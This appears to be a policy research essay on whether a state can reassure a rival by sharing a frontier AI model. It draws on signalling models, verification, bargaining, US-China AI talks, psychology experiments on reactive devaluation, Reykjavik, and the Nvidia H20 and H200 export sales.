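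Sharing the full package lowers the benign state's payoff by 11.4, just under the 12 it gains from calm. If it valued calm at 11, it would refuse. Sharing the methods is already enough to distinguish it from the aggressor, but it might need to share the full package if the aggressor valued calm more. An aggressor that valued calm at 30 would share behaviour and methods but not computing capacity, so only the full package would distinguish it from a benign state. An aggressor that valued calm at 48 would share everything, so even the full package would not distinguish the two.

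These results depend heavily on the assumption that the methods would stay exclusive for 10 months. With the other numbers unchanged, sharing behaviour and methods is informative only if the methods would have stayed exclusive for more than 6 months. A strong developer in the rival state might discover equivalent methods in 5 months. The package would then cost 2.7 and 10.8, and both kinds of state would share it. Beren and Lambert's points about Chinese developers weaken the reply for this reason.

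Simple addition can also overstate the cost, because the parts work together. Methods are not much use to a rival that lacks the chips to apply them. If it could exploit only half their value, the sharer would in effect keep the other half, and the cost would again fall to 2.7 and 10.8. Chips raise the opposite problem. A developer that shares a file keeps its own copy, but a state that ships chips abroad no longer has them, so it may lose more than its exclusivity. (If it only rents out access, it can cut the rival off later, which gives it leverage.)

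### When parts are missing

An aggressor could share only the behaviour and claim that the package was complete. It would give up 4.8 and gain 12. If the rival can't tell the difference, including the methods makes a handover no more convincing, and the rival's confidence should stay at 50 per cent. A benign state then has little reason to include them, because it would give up 4.2 instead of 1.2 without reassuring the rival any further.

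The rival might notice eventually, when its engineers fail to build a successor. But they could fail for other reasons, and by then the sharer may have a much better model.

A benign state may also have good reasons to leave something out. CAISI warns that whoever runs a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, so the sharer can't rely on the model to refuse dangerous requests after the handover. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or hazardous biology tasks it received. A government might be willing to give its rival a strong general model but first remove the model's knowledge of pathogens. It might also withhold training methods if it thought they would be easy to steal from the rival's laboratories.

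Suppose the rival can tell whether a package is complete, and that all hegemony-seeking states leave out the methods, while four in ten benign states do so for safety. If the rival initially thought the sharer was 50 per cent likely to be benign, an incomplete package should lower that to $0.2/(0.2 + 0.5)$, or about 29 per cent. A benign state that left out the methods for safety would therefore look less benign. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on what the sharer would leave out, and why.

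The American locks against unauthorised nuclear use were much easier to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. It would probably be much harder to explain how to train a frontier model while leaving out the dangerous parts.

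### Can the rival check?

The easiest check is to run the model and see whether it performs as promised. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights, running them on its own servers and reproducing Z.ai's results on two tests. A rival could do the same with a shared model and would quickly find out if it was weaker than the sharer claimed. This check would not reveal the training methods or any better model that the sharer had kept. The rival would also need to look for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that the sharer could exploit later. An article in Just Security treats backdoors as something that testers can measure.

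Joint testing would go further. Engineers from both countries could give the same tasks to the shared model and to the one the sharer's own agencies use. If the agencies' model did much better, the engineers would know that the sharer had held something back. The British and American test of Kimi K3 shows how two governments can run such an evaluation together, but they are close allies, and the developer's hosting arrangements still limited them to a selection of tests. UK AISI / CAISI had to estimate K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. Bucknall and colleagues warn that safety cooperation can expose sensitive national security information. A good test of cyberattack skills, for example, might show a rival which weaknesses a government worries about most.

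The rival could check the methods by using them to train a model from scratch. If the result was about as good as the sharer's model, the methods must be essentially complete. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the sharer might have left out a crucial step or the rival's engineers might lack tacit knowledge that nobody had deliberately withheld. A full training run also takes months and many chips, so the rival might finish it after the lead had disappeared. It could train a much smaller model first and compare its progress with the sharer's records, but some techniques matter only at large scale. Working alongside the sharer's engineers would help with both problems, which is another argument for the joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose.

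Imperfect inspections can still be useful. Suppose a state that leaves out the methods gets no calm if inspectors catch it, even though it has already handed over the behaviour. If inspectors catch half of such states, an aggressor can expect calm worth 6 for a loss of 4.8, so it will try leaving the methods out. A package that passes inspection should then raise the rival's confidence that the state is benign from 50 per cent to 67. If inspectors catch more than 60 per cent, the expected calm is worth less than 4.8 and the aggressor won't try, so a benign state that passes has proved its intentions. But if the aggressor valued calm at 48, no detection rate would let a benign state prove its intentions, because an aggressor that expected to be caught would include the methods, at a loss of 16.8, and pass the inspection honestly.

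Nobody knows what a realistic detection rate would be. Bucknall and colleagues think research on verifying AI agreements is one of the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union developed ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War. But instruments can measure how a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, whereas a government could train a better model in an ordinary-looking data centre while giving its rival a complete, working copy of the previous one.

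## What bargaining leverage does the sharer give up?

A state that gives its best AI model to a rival could have asked for something in return, such as lower tariffs or a promise to stay away from a disputed island. Giving up that deal might make the handover a sacrifice even when the state's lead is short.

### What the rival would have paid

In the basic model, sharing a two-month lead costs a benign state 2 and a hegemony-seeking state 8, against calm worth 12, and an extra cost above 4 and up to 10 stops only the hegemony-seeking state. A concession that either state could have won by bargaining can be that extra cost. If it is worth $K$ to both, a handover proves good intentions when

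$$4 < K \le 10.$$

But a short lead also reduces what the leader can get in exchange for the model, because a rival that will have an equivalent in two months gains only two months of early use. If early use is worth 3 a month to the rival, and the leader can capture half of that value, $K$ is 3. The two kinds of state then give up 5 and 11 by sharing, and both still share. If early use is worth 6 a month, $K$ is 6 and only the benign state shares. If the model has already leaked, $K$ is 0 because the leader has nothing left to trade.

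Bargaining leverage in effect makes each month of the lead more valuable, by the same amount for both kinds of state. This changes which leads are informative.

| Monthly value of early use to the rival | Monthly price the leader could get | Leads at which only the benign state shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Over 3 months, up to 12 |
| 3 | 1.5 | Over 2.2 months, up to 4.8 |
| 6 | 3 | Over 1.7 months, up to 3 |

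Giving up leverage can make sharing a credible signal when the lead is two or three months long, but it can also stop a benign state from sharing a longer lead. With a 6-month lead and the table's highest value for concessions, the benign state would give up 6 in exclusive use and 18 in concessions, which is far more than calm is worth to it.

When the lead is very short, sharing can't reassure the rival unless the rival badly needs early use of the model. With half a month left, an aggressor would still share the model unless early use were worth more than 40 a month to the rival. A rival might value early use that highly just before a war, but the leader would then have other reasons not to help.

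### Keeping the lead or selling it

Adding $K$ to the value of the lost months assumes that the leader could have had both the concession and the lead. This is possible if it can rent out supervised access that helps the rival's hospitals but is useless for attacking networks. If the rival will make the concession only in return for the whole model, the trade ends the exclusive months just as a gift would. The leader then has to choose between the lead and the concession, so by giving the model away it loses only the more valuable of the two.

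In the two-month lead example, suppose the model could be sold for 6, but a sale would bring no calm. Without a gift, the benign state would do best to sell for 6, and the aggressor would do best to keep its lead, worth 8. Both prefer the calm a gift would bring, worth 12, so both give the model away. At a price above 12, both would sell. No price makes the gift informative, because the aggressor could keep the lead or collect the price, but not both.

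The reply from leverage therefore works only if the leader could have won a concession without sharing the capability. The result also depends on which type of leader values the concession more. Suppose the rival would have yielded a disputed territory worth 1 to a benign state and 6 to an aggressor. Forgoing it raises the total loss from sharing to 3 for the benign state and 14 for the aggressor, so only the benign state shares. Now suppose the rival would instead have accepted safety inspections worth 11 to a benign state and 3 to an aggressor. The total loss is then 13 for the benign state and 11 for the aggressor, and only the aggressor shares, because a benign state that cares a great deal about safety would rather use its leverage to get the inspections.

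The rival knows what it would have conceded for the model, but it can only guess how much the sharer values its months of exclusive access. If the rival had offered a concession, and the sharer had declined it and then shared the model without asking for anything in return, both governments would know what the sharer had turned down. But a rival that expects to be given the model has little reason to make an offer first.

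### Gifts and sales

A sale usually reveals less than a gift because the seller has an obvious selfish motive, but the price can still be informative. With a two-month lead, and again assuming that a sale does not calm the rival, a benign state would sell for anything above 2 and an aggressor only for more than 8. If the sharer accepts 9, the rival learns nothing about the sharer's aims. If the sharer accepts 5, the rival has good evidence that the sharer is benign, since an aggressor would have refused that price.

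In 1940, after France had fallen and while the United States was still neutral, Britain gave the Americans some of its most valuable military secrets without first demanding a commitment in return. The scientist Henry Tizard led a mission to Washington that brought the cavity magnetron, a small device that made powerful short-wave radar practical. Churchill had been in no hurry to share secrets before the Americans were closer to entering the war, and he feared that the information would reach Berlin. The Americans did not immediately hand over the bombsight that the British wanted, but they soon began to develop and manufacture radar on a scale that Britain could not match.

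The mission is only a limited guide to sharing AI with a rival. Britain needed American factories and wanted the United States to use what it received. Britain was also the weaker country, and it wasn't trying to convince Washington that it had no plans to dominate the United States. Its experience suggests that a state can gain more by giving first than by haggling, at least when the recipient is friendly. That September, Britain also made an ordinary trade with the United States, granting leases on military bases and receiving fifty old destroyers, and each government could see why the other had agreed.

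### Buying restraint

A trade can change what the rival does even if it reveals nothing about the leader's intentions. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which a leader shares some of its knowledge and a laggard stops trying to overtake it.

In each period, each state in the model decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. One discovery will be a breakthrough that benefits the state that makes it and hurts the other, but neither state knows how far away it is. The gap between the states is the number of discoveries by which one leads the other.

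Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it passes on one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the breakthrough for itself. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends and the states act as they would have without it.

The gap at which the states can avoid a race depends on how much they gain from ordinary discoveries before the breakthrough.

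| Gain from an ordinary discovery | Gap at which the states can avoid a race |
|---|---|
| Small | Any gap above some minimum |
| Medium | At most a middle range, neither too small nor too large |
| Very large | None |

When the gains are small, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept the deal or even give up without one. When the gains are medium, the laggard would keep researching however far behind it was. A deal then requires a gap large enough that the laggard prefers help to a race, but small enough that the leader fears being overtaken. Stafford and Trager find that such a range exists if discoveries are frequent enough, each is unlikely enough to be the breakthrough, and the stakes of reaching it first are high enough.

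In Stafford and Trager's worked example, the deal succeeds only if the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race. At three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing because the laggard probably won't catch up. With other parameter values, the deal works across a wider range of gaps. When they reduced the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 per period, the leader refused to share at any gap. Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because the leader will give up more to keep a close competitor out of the race.

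In the model, a state can gain knowledge only through its own research or from a leader that chooses to share, so there are no leaks. Leaks would probably damage the deal in two ways. They could reduce the gap from two discoveries to one, and the laggard would then want to race. They could also give the laggard the older discoveries without a deal, so it would have less reason to give up its own research for them. A short lead is therefore a problem for trades as well as gifts.

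*The IAEA Solution* shows why paying the laggard in cash, which can't leak, can fail. A laggard that lives on payments and does no research falls further behind, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing before it is too late. The leader foresees that too, so the deal never gets started. Shared knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race. Cash fails in this way mainly when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is still far off, and in some other cases only cash works.

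The laggard learns almost nothing about the leader's aims from such a deal. If both sides keep to it, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and a state seeking hegemony would want that at least as much as a benign one. The laggard accepts because racing looks worse, but it may still fear the leader as much as before. If it expected the breakthrough to mean permanent domination, a supply of older discoveries might not persuade it to stop racing.

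The laggard may also have trouble telling whether the leader is cheating. Stafford and Trager consider a version in which the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on fixed dates instead. This can work, but after a run of failed research the leader may have nothing new to share when the date arrives. The laggard can't tell whether the leader has found nothing or is withholding a discovery, and the deal collapses.

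### Rewards that continue

Mueller, in the book by Kreps and colleagues, notes that promises of rewards can be as hard to believe as threats, because states can abandon agreements and friendly intentions can change. He thinks rewards tend to work best when they are ongoing, depend on good behaviour, and come with agreements that leave little incentive to cheat.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent for using access to technology as leverage. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a draft that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build one within a decade. By the time the United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968, the superpowers had added articles that promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. A country that later wanted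 a bomb risked losing this help. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made their assistance conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements.

Stafford and Trager treat the treaty as a real example of their bargain, but they report evidence on both sides. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, and one historian denies that the United States meant the treaty as a trade. Alliances also gave many countries a reason not to build a bomb, so it's hard to say how much of their restraint was due to the technology they received.

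Model weights make a poor reward of this kind, because the sharer can't take them back. Access through the sharer's own servers fits Mueller's advice much better, because the sharer can renew it each month or cut it off. But a sharer that can cut the rival off has kept most of its leverage, so an aggressor could offer access on those terms without giving up much. The rival therefore probably learns least about the sharer's intentions from the arrangement that best controls its own behaviour.

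In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis divide current proposals into three groups. States or companies could share the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power and training methods; access to finished systems, perhaps at lower prices for poorer countries; or the profits, for instance through a global fund. Many of these proposals are meant for countries with little AI of their own, but they could also make losing an AI race seem less bad to a competitor. Leading states could offer access only to countries that accept common safety standards.

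Clare and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models is falling quickly. This is like the leak objection applied to a trade, because a government is unlikely to accept inspections in return for something its companies can download for free.

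A share of the profits would keep its value even if every model leaked. It could also give the recipient more freedom than access to a foreign system would. Clare and colleagues note that some forms of sharing create dependencies that a leading state could use to influence the recipient. That is a drawback for the recipient, but it may be part of why sharing appeals to the leader. Profit sharing also has practical obstacles, and a laggard that relied on it could face the problem Stafford and Trager found with cash, that the leader might stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to compete.

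### What Washington and Beijing traded in 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began to exchange promises about AI safety, but neither announced an offer to hand over a frontier model. They first discussed an official dialogue in May, when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quoted Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, who called talking to China about AI a matter of "self-preservation". She thought the talks could show Washington where China was succeeding or failing and help it understand weaknesses it might exploit. Her argument gives Beijing little reason to see an American invitation to talk as a sign of goodwill.

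US Treasury Secretary Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said the system would not require the two countries to trust each other first, because it rests on vulnerabilities they share. Such a system might prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but an aggressor that feared an accidental war would want it too.

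The talks took place within the two countries' existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That made it easier, at least in principle, to exchange progress on AI for progress on tariffs. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel. They also planned another round of the dialogue, which the White House said would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

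On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). This would be a small example of the knowledge sharing that Stafford and Trager describe. But neither country would be promising to stop developing anything, so both would keep racing, though perhaps a little more carefully.

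Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should let AI launch a major military operation by itself. The Chinese account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and wanted AI always to remain under human control.

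The planned dialogue between officials was separate from the leaders' meeting. The two governments scheduled it for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. That date met the November deadline for the exchange, but no public report yet confirms that the exchange took place or what the officials shared.

The two governments had much more leverage over each other outside the AI dialogue. Washington tightened its limits on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until later in November. A wider trade truce ran until 10 January 2027. Each government could restore or withdraw something the other needed, so both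 had reason to keep bargaining but little evidence of the other's goodwill.

Kyle Chan of Brookings thought that Trump's confidence in America's AI lead made it easier for him to approve the talks. But Chan called a grand bargain "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Bessent described the US lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and did not suggest that the United States would give up any of it (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

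## How do people and governments read offers that cost little?

The signalling model assumes that a rival can estimate roughly how much the giver gave up by making a gift, and what a state with other aims would have done. People can do this to some extent, but not reliably. In experiments, they have trusted promises more when making them took effort, and thought less of proposals when an adversary made them.

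### Stale bread and the discounting principle

A baker who gives away bread at eight in the morning looks generous. If she gives it away at closing time, customers may think that it would have been stale by the next day anyway. She may be just as generous, but they have less reason to think so.

People give less weight to one possible cause of an act when they can see another that would also explain it. The social psychologist Harold Kelley called this the discounting principle in the early 1970s. When a state hands over an AI capability that will soon leak, the coming leak is an explanation other than goodwill. Kelley also described the opposite effect, augmentation, in which observers give more credit to someone's character if she acts despite an obstacle or a loss. A costly signal between states works by augmentation, and the coming leak removes the loss it depends on.

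The recipient need not discount such an offer entirely, though. Some bakers throw away their unsold bread, so a customer still learns a little about a baker who gives it away. Similarly, a rival learns a little from a handover because some hegemony-seeking states would have refused to make it.

People may also discount such offers less than they should. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had American students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 to 70. When the students believed the writer had chosen a side, their estimates averaged about 60 for a favourable essay and 17 for a hostile one. When they believed an instructor had assigned the side, the essay was poor evidence of the writer's views, but their estimates still averaged 44 and 23, a gap about half as large.

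In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) found a similar effect with promises. Recipients more often trusted promises that took the sender more effort to make, though these carried the same information as the easier ones. The people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy, and recipients, when asked directly, did not say they believed them more. This is a working paper about strangers in an experiment, but it suggests that an expensive and uninformative gesture, like the monument to friendship, might win some trust after all, which an aggressor could exploit.

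### When an adversary makes the offer

Neither the essay writers nor Bradley's senders were anyone's enemies. People treat an enemy's offers much more harshly, which psychologists call reactive devaluation.

Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, describes a study in which he, Constance Stillinger and others asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The terms were always the same, but pedestrians were told different things about who had proposed them. Among those told that the plan came from Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80 per cent among those told it came from a group of analysts, and 44 per cent among those told it came from Mikhail Gorbachev.

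Another study asked Stanford students about two ways the university might reduce its investments linked to apartheid South Africa. One was immediate but partial divestment, and the other was a deadline for full divestment if conditions there did not improve. When students heard that the university was about to adopt the deadline, 85 per cent rated partial divestment as the bigger concession, compared with only 40 per cent when they heard that it was about to adopt partial divestment. The students seem to have valued a concession less once the university was about to make it.

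When a state shares a model to reassure a rival, the rival may take the willingness to share as evidence that the model can't be worth much. It would then think the state had given up little, even if the state's lead would otherwise have lasted a year.

Some of this is reasonable. If an opponent who knows more than you do is keen on a deal, that is evidence that the deal suits the opponent, and perhaps that it doesn't suit you. It made sense for an American pedestrian who couldn't judge a missile treaty on its merits to consider who had written it. The Stanford students had less reason to rely on the source, because they could compare two short and fairly simple plans.

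*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the effect in a conflict where the participants had much more at stake. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they believed the Palestinians had written it. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks, unlike Jewish doves, also thought a proposal from their own dovish government was bad for their people and good for the Palestinians, so the hawks' distrust didn't depend on nationality alone. A handover might divide a rival's government in the same way, if its hawks distrust both the foreigners offering the model and the colleagues who want to accept it.

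### Who changes their mind?

Costly concessions are meant to overcome this suspicion. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) object that theorists usually treat cost as a property of the signal, even though the recipient has to perceive it. They ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals pushed opinions further apart: the respondents who needed reassurance least updated their views most, while the most suspicious moved little.

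Kertzer and colleagues explain this by motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that suits one's outlook and look for flaws in the rest. They may well be right, but growing disagreement is not enough to prove it. Suppose a benign state is three times as likely as a hostile one to make a certain concession. Someone who put the chance of good intentions at 60 per cent should raise it to 82 per cent, and someone who started at 10 per cent should raise it to 25. The gap between them grows from 50 points to 57, even though both have reasoned perfectly. If the suspicious person also thinks the concession was easy to make, she should raise her estimate even less.

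In practice, a rival's distrust is therefore difficult to separate from its judgment that the sharer is giving up little. The sharer can publish careful estimates of how long its lead would have lasted, but a distrustful rival may assume that the estimates are also for show.

Senders may overestimate how much a costly signal will sway the receiver. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments in which players could pay to show that they were determined to get their way. Players whom Quek had randomly made more determined were more likely to pay, but receivers didn't back down as often as the senders expected. The experiments tested signals of resolve rather than goodwill, so they are only indirect evidence about a handover. Still, a government that has given up eight months of exclusive access will be very aware of the loss, and may wrongly assume that its rival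 is too.

### Does a good record help?

A state's past conduct seems to have a small effect on how people read its assurances. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro gave 1,028 American adults an imaginary crisis in which China demanded recognition of its claim to islands that Japan controls. China's leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations if Washington agreed. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam, and others read that it had made further demands after that agreement. The researchers separately varied whether China or the United States was stronger in the region.

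Respondents rated on a five-point scale how likely China was to cause trouble even if it got the islands. The good record raised their confidence in China's assurance by 0.34 points, while military superiority lowered it by 0.18. Both effects were statistically significant, but China's record explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

The finding about power is a problem for a state that leads in AI. As its lead grows, its rival wants reassurance more but is less inclined to believe the leader. A good record could make up for this, but a state can't build one in the few months before its newest model leaks.

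A bad record can also hurt. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up broke an earlier commitment to peace. This isolates the effect of a broken promise better than the Vietnam example did, because the build-up was the same whether or not it broke a promise.

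The broken promise lowered the credibility of China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale. The share of respondents who thought China was likely to keep its word fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, average credibility fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. However, respondents did not become significantly less willing to work with either government, and on Takei's other measures, such as trust in each country's citizens, the broken promise did no more damage to China than to Japan.

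A sharer that promised to hand over every new model would presumably be in China's position in this experiment, because the audience that matters is a rival. It would then lose credibility if it broke the promise. Takei leaves open whether the risk of losing credibility would make the promise more believable when it is made.

### Citizens and heads of government

Nearly all of these studies tested members of the public or students. A foreign minister has intelligence reports, advisers who argue, and much more reason to get the answer right. Cebul and colleagues argue that elites should reason in the same direction as the public, perhaps more strongly, because they are better at thinking several moves ahead. Their study found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers, but none of those respondents were policymakers.

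A 2018 experiment by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon tested current and former members of the Israeli parliament. Costly signals of resolve worked on the politicians as well as on the public. The politicians varied widely in how credible they found the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. So expertise may not stop people from interpreting signals through their prior beliefs. The experiment concerned threats, though, and politicians who take an adversary's troop movements seriously might still dismiss its gifts. Quek also notes that policymakers rarely cite another state's sunk costs when explaining their judgements.

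Governments have also doubted assurances in the past. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues from nuclear disputes with South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran that coercion often fails because the target expects punishment even if it complies. Cebul and colleagues quote the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz, who complained to United Nations inspectors that Iraq could meet 70 per cent of their demands and still have no guarantee against attack. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi accepted American assurances in 2003 and gave up his nuclear programme, but eight years later the United States joined a military intervention against his regime. A government that remembers Libya might reasonably question whether a friendly gesture from Washington this year predicts American policy over the next decade.

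### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union feared that the United States might attack first if it had a shield against retaliation. Reagan responded that he would share the technology, and he repeated the offer to Gorbachev at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986.

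Gorbachev said he couldn't take the idea of sharing missile defences seriously. He pointed out that the Americans would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery, and said that sharing the defences would be "a second American revolution".

A state seeking dominance would find working missile defences much harder to give away than an AI model that is about to leak. But Reagan gave up nothing by promising to share them, because the system didn't exist and he would leave office long before it could. Gorbachev could have dismissed the offer for that reason alone. Instead, he compared it with what Washington was already doing, and reasoned soundly that a government that withholds minor technology from a rival probably won't hand over its most important military secret.

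In 1981 and 1982, Reagan restricted sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union and tried to stop European companies from supplying it. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that American arms control in the 1980s aimed to limit Soviet advantages, such as numbers of weapons, while leaving American strengths in high technology unconstrained. An offer to share that technology must have seemed out of character to a Soviet official who had noticed this.

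Gorbachev also had a tactical reason to scoff. He wanted to confine the American programme to the laboratory, and he would have weakened his case by accepting that the Soviet Union would get the results. The summit broke down over this restriction. What he said in the negotiations is therefore imperfect evidence of what he believed.

General distrust does not explain everything either, because fourteen months later Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to abolish their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Both sides had to destroy weapons, and each could send inspectors to watch the other do it. Gorbachev was evidently willing to deal with an American president he did not fully trust, as long as he didn't have to rely on a promise about the distant future.

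A year before Reykjavik, the Americans had themselves doubted a Soviet gesture. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan's officials replied that the Soviets had just finished an intensive series of tests and could easily pause without losing much. Their reply is an example of Kelley's discounting principle. It also closely resembles the leak objection, because the officials were arguing that the Soviets had given up only tests they weren't going to run for a while anyway.

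Gorbachev then extended the pause several times, until February 1987, while the Americans went on testing. His sacrifice grew with each extension, but the United States never joined. Its officials may still not have been persuaded, or they may just as easily have wanted to keep testing for their own reasons, whatever they thought of Gorbachev. *Quick on the Draw*, a study of negativity bias in how Americans read costly signals, describes American opinion as still divided over Soviet intentions despite Moscow's conciliatory gestures.

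### Selling China the fourth-best chip

In 2025 the United States allowed exports to China that its own officials said gave very little away. Nvidia had designed the H20, a chip for running AI models, to stay within US limits on chip sales to China. In April the Commerce Department began to require a licence for it, which in effect stopped sales. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

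Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on television by saying that the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or third-best chip. He wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", and he connected the decision to a trade deal over Chinese magnets. In August Trump called the H20 obsolete and said that China already had an equivalent under another name. This is step 3 of the leak objection, stated by the president who was making the offer. The government also arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue.

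Beijing responded coldly. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 had backdoors, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. The Financial Times reported that they did so partly because senior leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting.

Sales of Nvidia's H20 chips almost disappeared. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before and as the restriction took effect. It sold none to customers in China in the next quarter, and only about $50 million worth in the quarter after that. Nvidia said large orders never came because of geopolitics and growing competition within China.

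In December Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip but still a generation behind its best. This time the government would take 25 per cent. The rules that followed in January 2026 required a review of each application and limited the volume relative to Nvidia's American sales. Chinese customs officers reportedly turned the chips away at first. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved the purchase of several hundred thousand, mainly for large internet companies. When Nvidia announced its results in late February, it had still earned no revenue from H200 sales to China and said it did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in.

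The comparison with a handover has serious limits. Washington never presented the sales as proof that it didn't seek dominance, so Beijing had no such claim to believe or reject. Chips are also sold for money, so the seller may have no other motive. They don't leak the way software does, because nobody can copy an H200 like a file, although smugglers can move some chips and Chinese companies can rent others abroad. The United States gave up little by selling the H20 because Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei had made progress, which resembles independent catch-up.

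A Chinese official therefore had several explanations for the sales to consider before goodwill: Nvidia's profits, the government's share of them, the magnets, and the wish to keep Chinese developers dependent. Yoder warns that hostile states have an incentive to disguise which issue motivates a cooperative act. The Americans removed much of that doubt by naming their motives, but those motives were not reassuring. The seller being a private company probably didn't make the sales more reassuring. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, another private developer, as an extension of American state power.

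Beijing also had good reasons to refuse the chips whatever it thought of American intentions. It wanted a domestic chip industry, and every H20 a Chinese company bought was an order Huawei didn't get. A buyer that had watched Washington cut off a product in April and restore it in July might prefer a worse chip with a steadier supply.

### Low cost, distrust or inconsistency?

The inconsistency between Reagan's promise to share and American export restrictions best explains Gorbachev's reply at Reykjavik. Gorbachev gave that reason himself, and the inconsistency was real. It is less likely that he thought Reagan was giving up too little, because he spoke as though real sharing would be a huge concession and doubted only that it would happen. Prior distrust is harder to rule out, because the export restrictions were also one of the reasons Moscow distrusted Reagan. If Washington had begun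 selling machine tools to the Soviet Union in 1985 and Gorbachev had still laughed at the offer, distrust would look like the better explanation.

China's reaction to the H20 probably depended partly on how little the US was giving up by selling it. Lutnick and Trump said publicly that the chip was second-rate, and if the Financial Times was right, this offended Chinese leaders. That shows that an offer can irritate its recipient when the sender is giving up little, but not that giving up more would have reassured China. The regulator's questions about backdoors suggest distrust, unless they were an excuse for protecting Huawei, and officials would have asked the same questions for either reason.

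The H200 was a much better chip than the H20, so it allows a rough check. If the main obstacle had been how little the US was giving up, Beijing should have welcomed the H200 more warmly. Beijing held the chips up at first but approved some purchases within two months, which is more than it seems to have done for the H20. Still, Nvidia had no sales to show by late February. A more valuable offer may therefore have helped a little, without overcoming the other obstacles. Even this is uncertain, because other conditions had changed in the meantime. China's own chips had improved, which would have made the H200 less attractive, but its internet companies had become more desperate for computing power, which would have made it more attractive.

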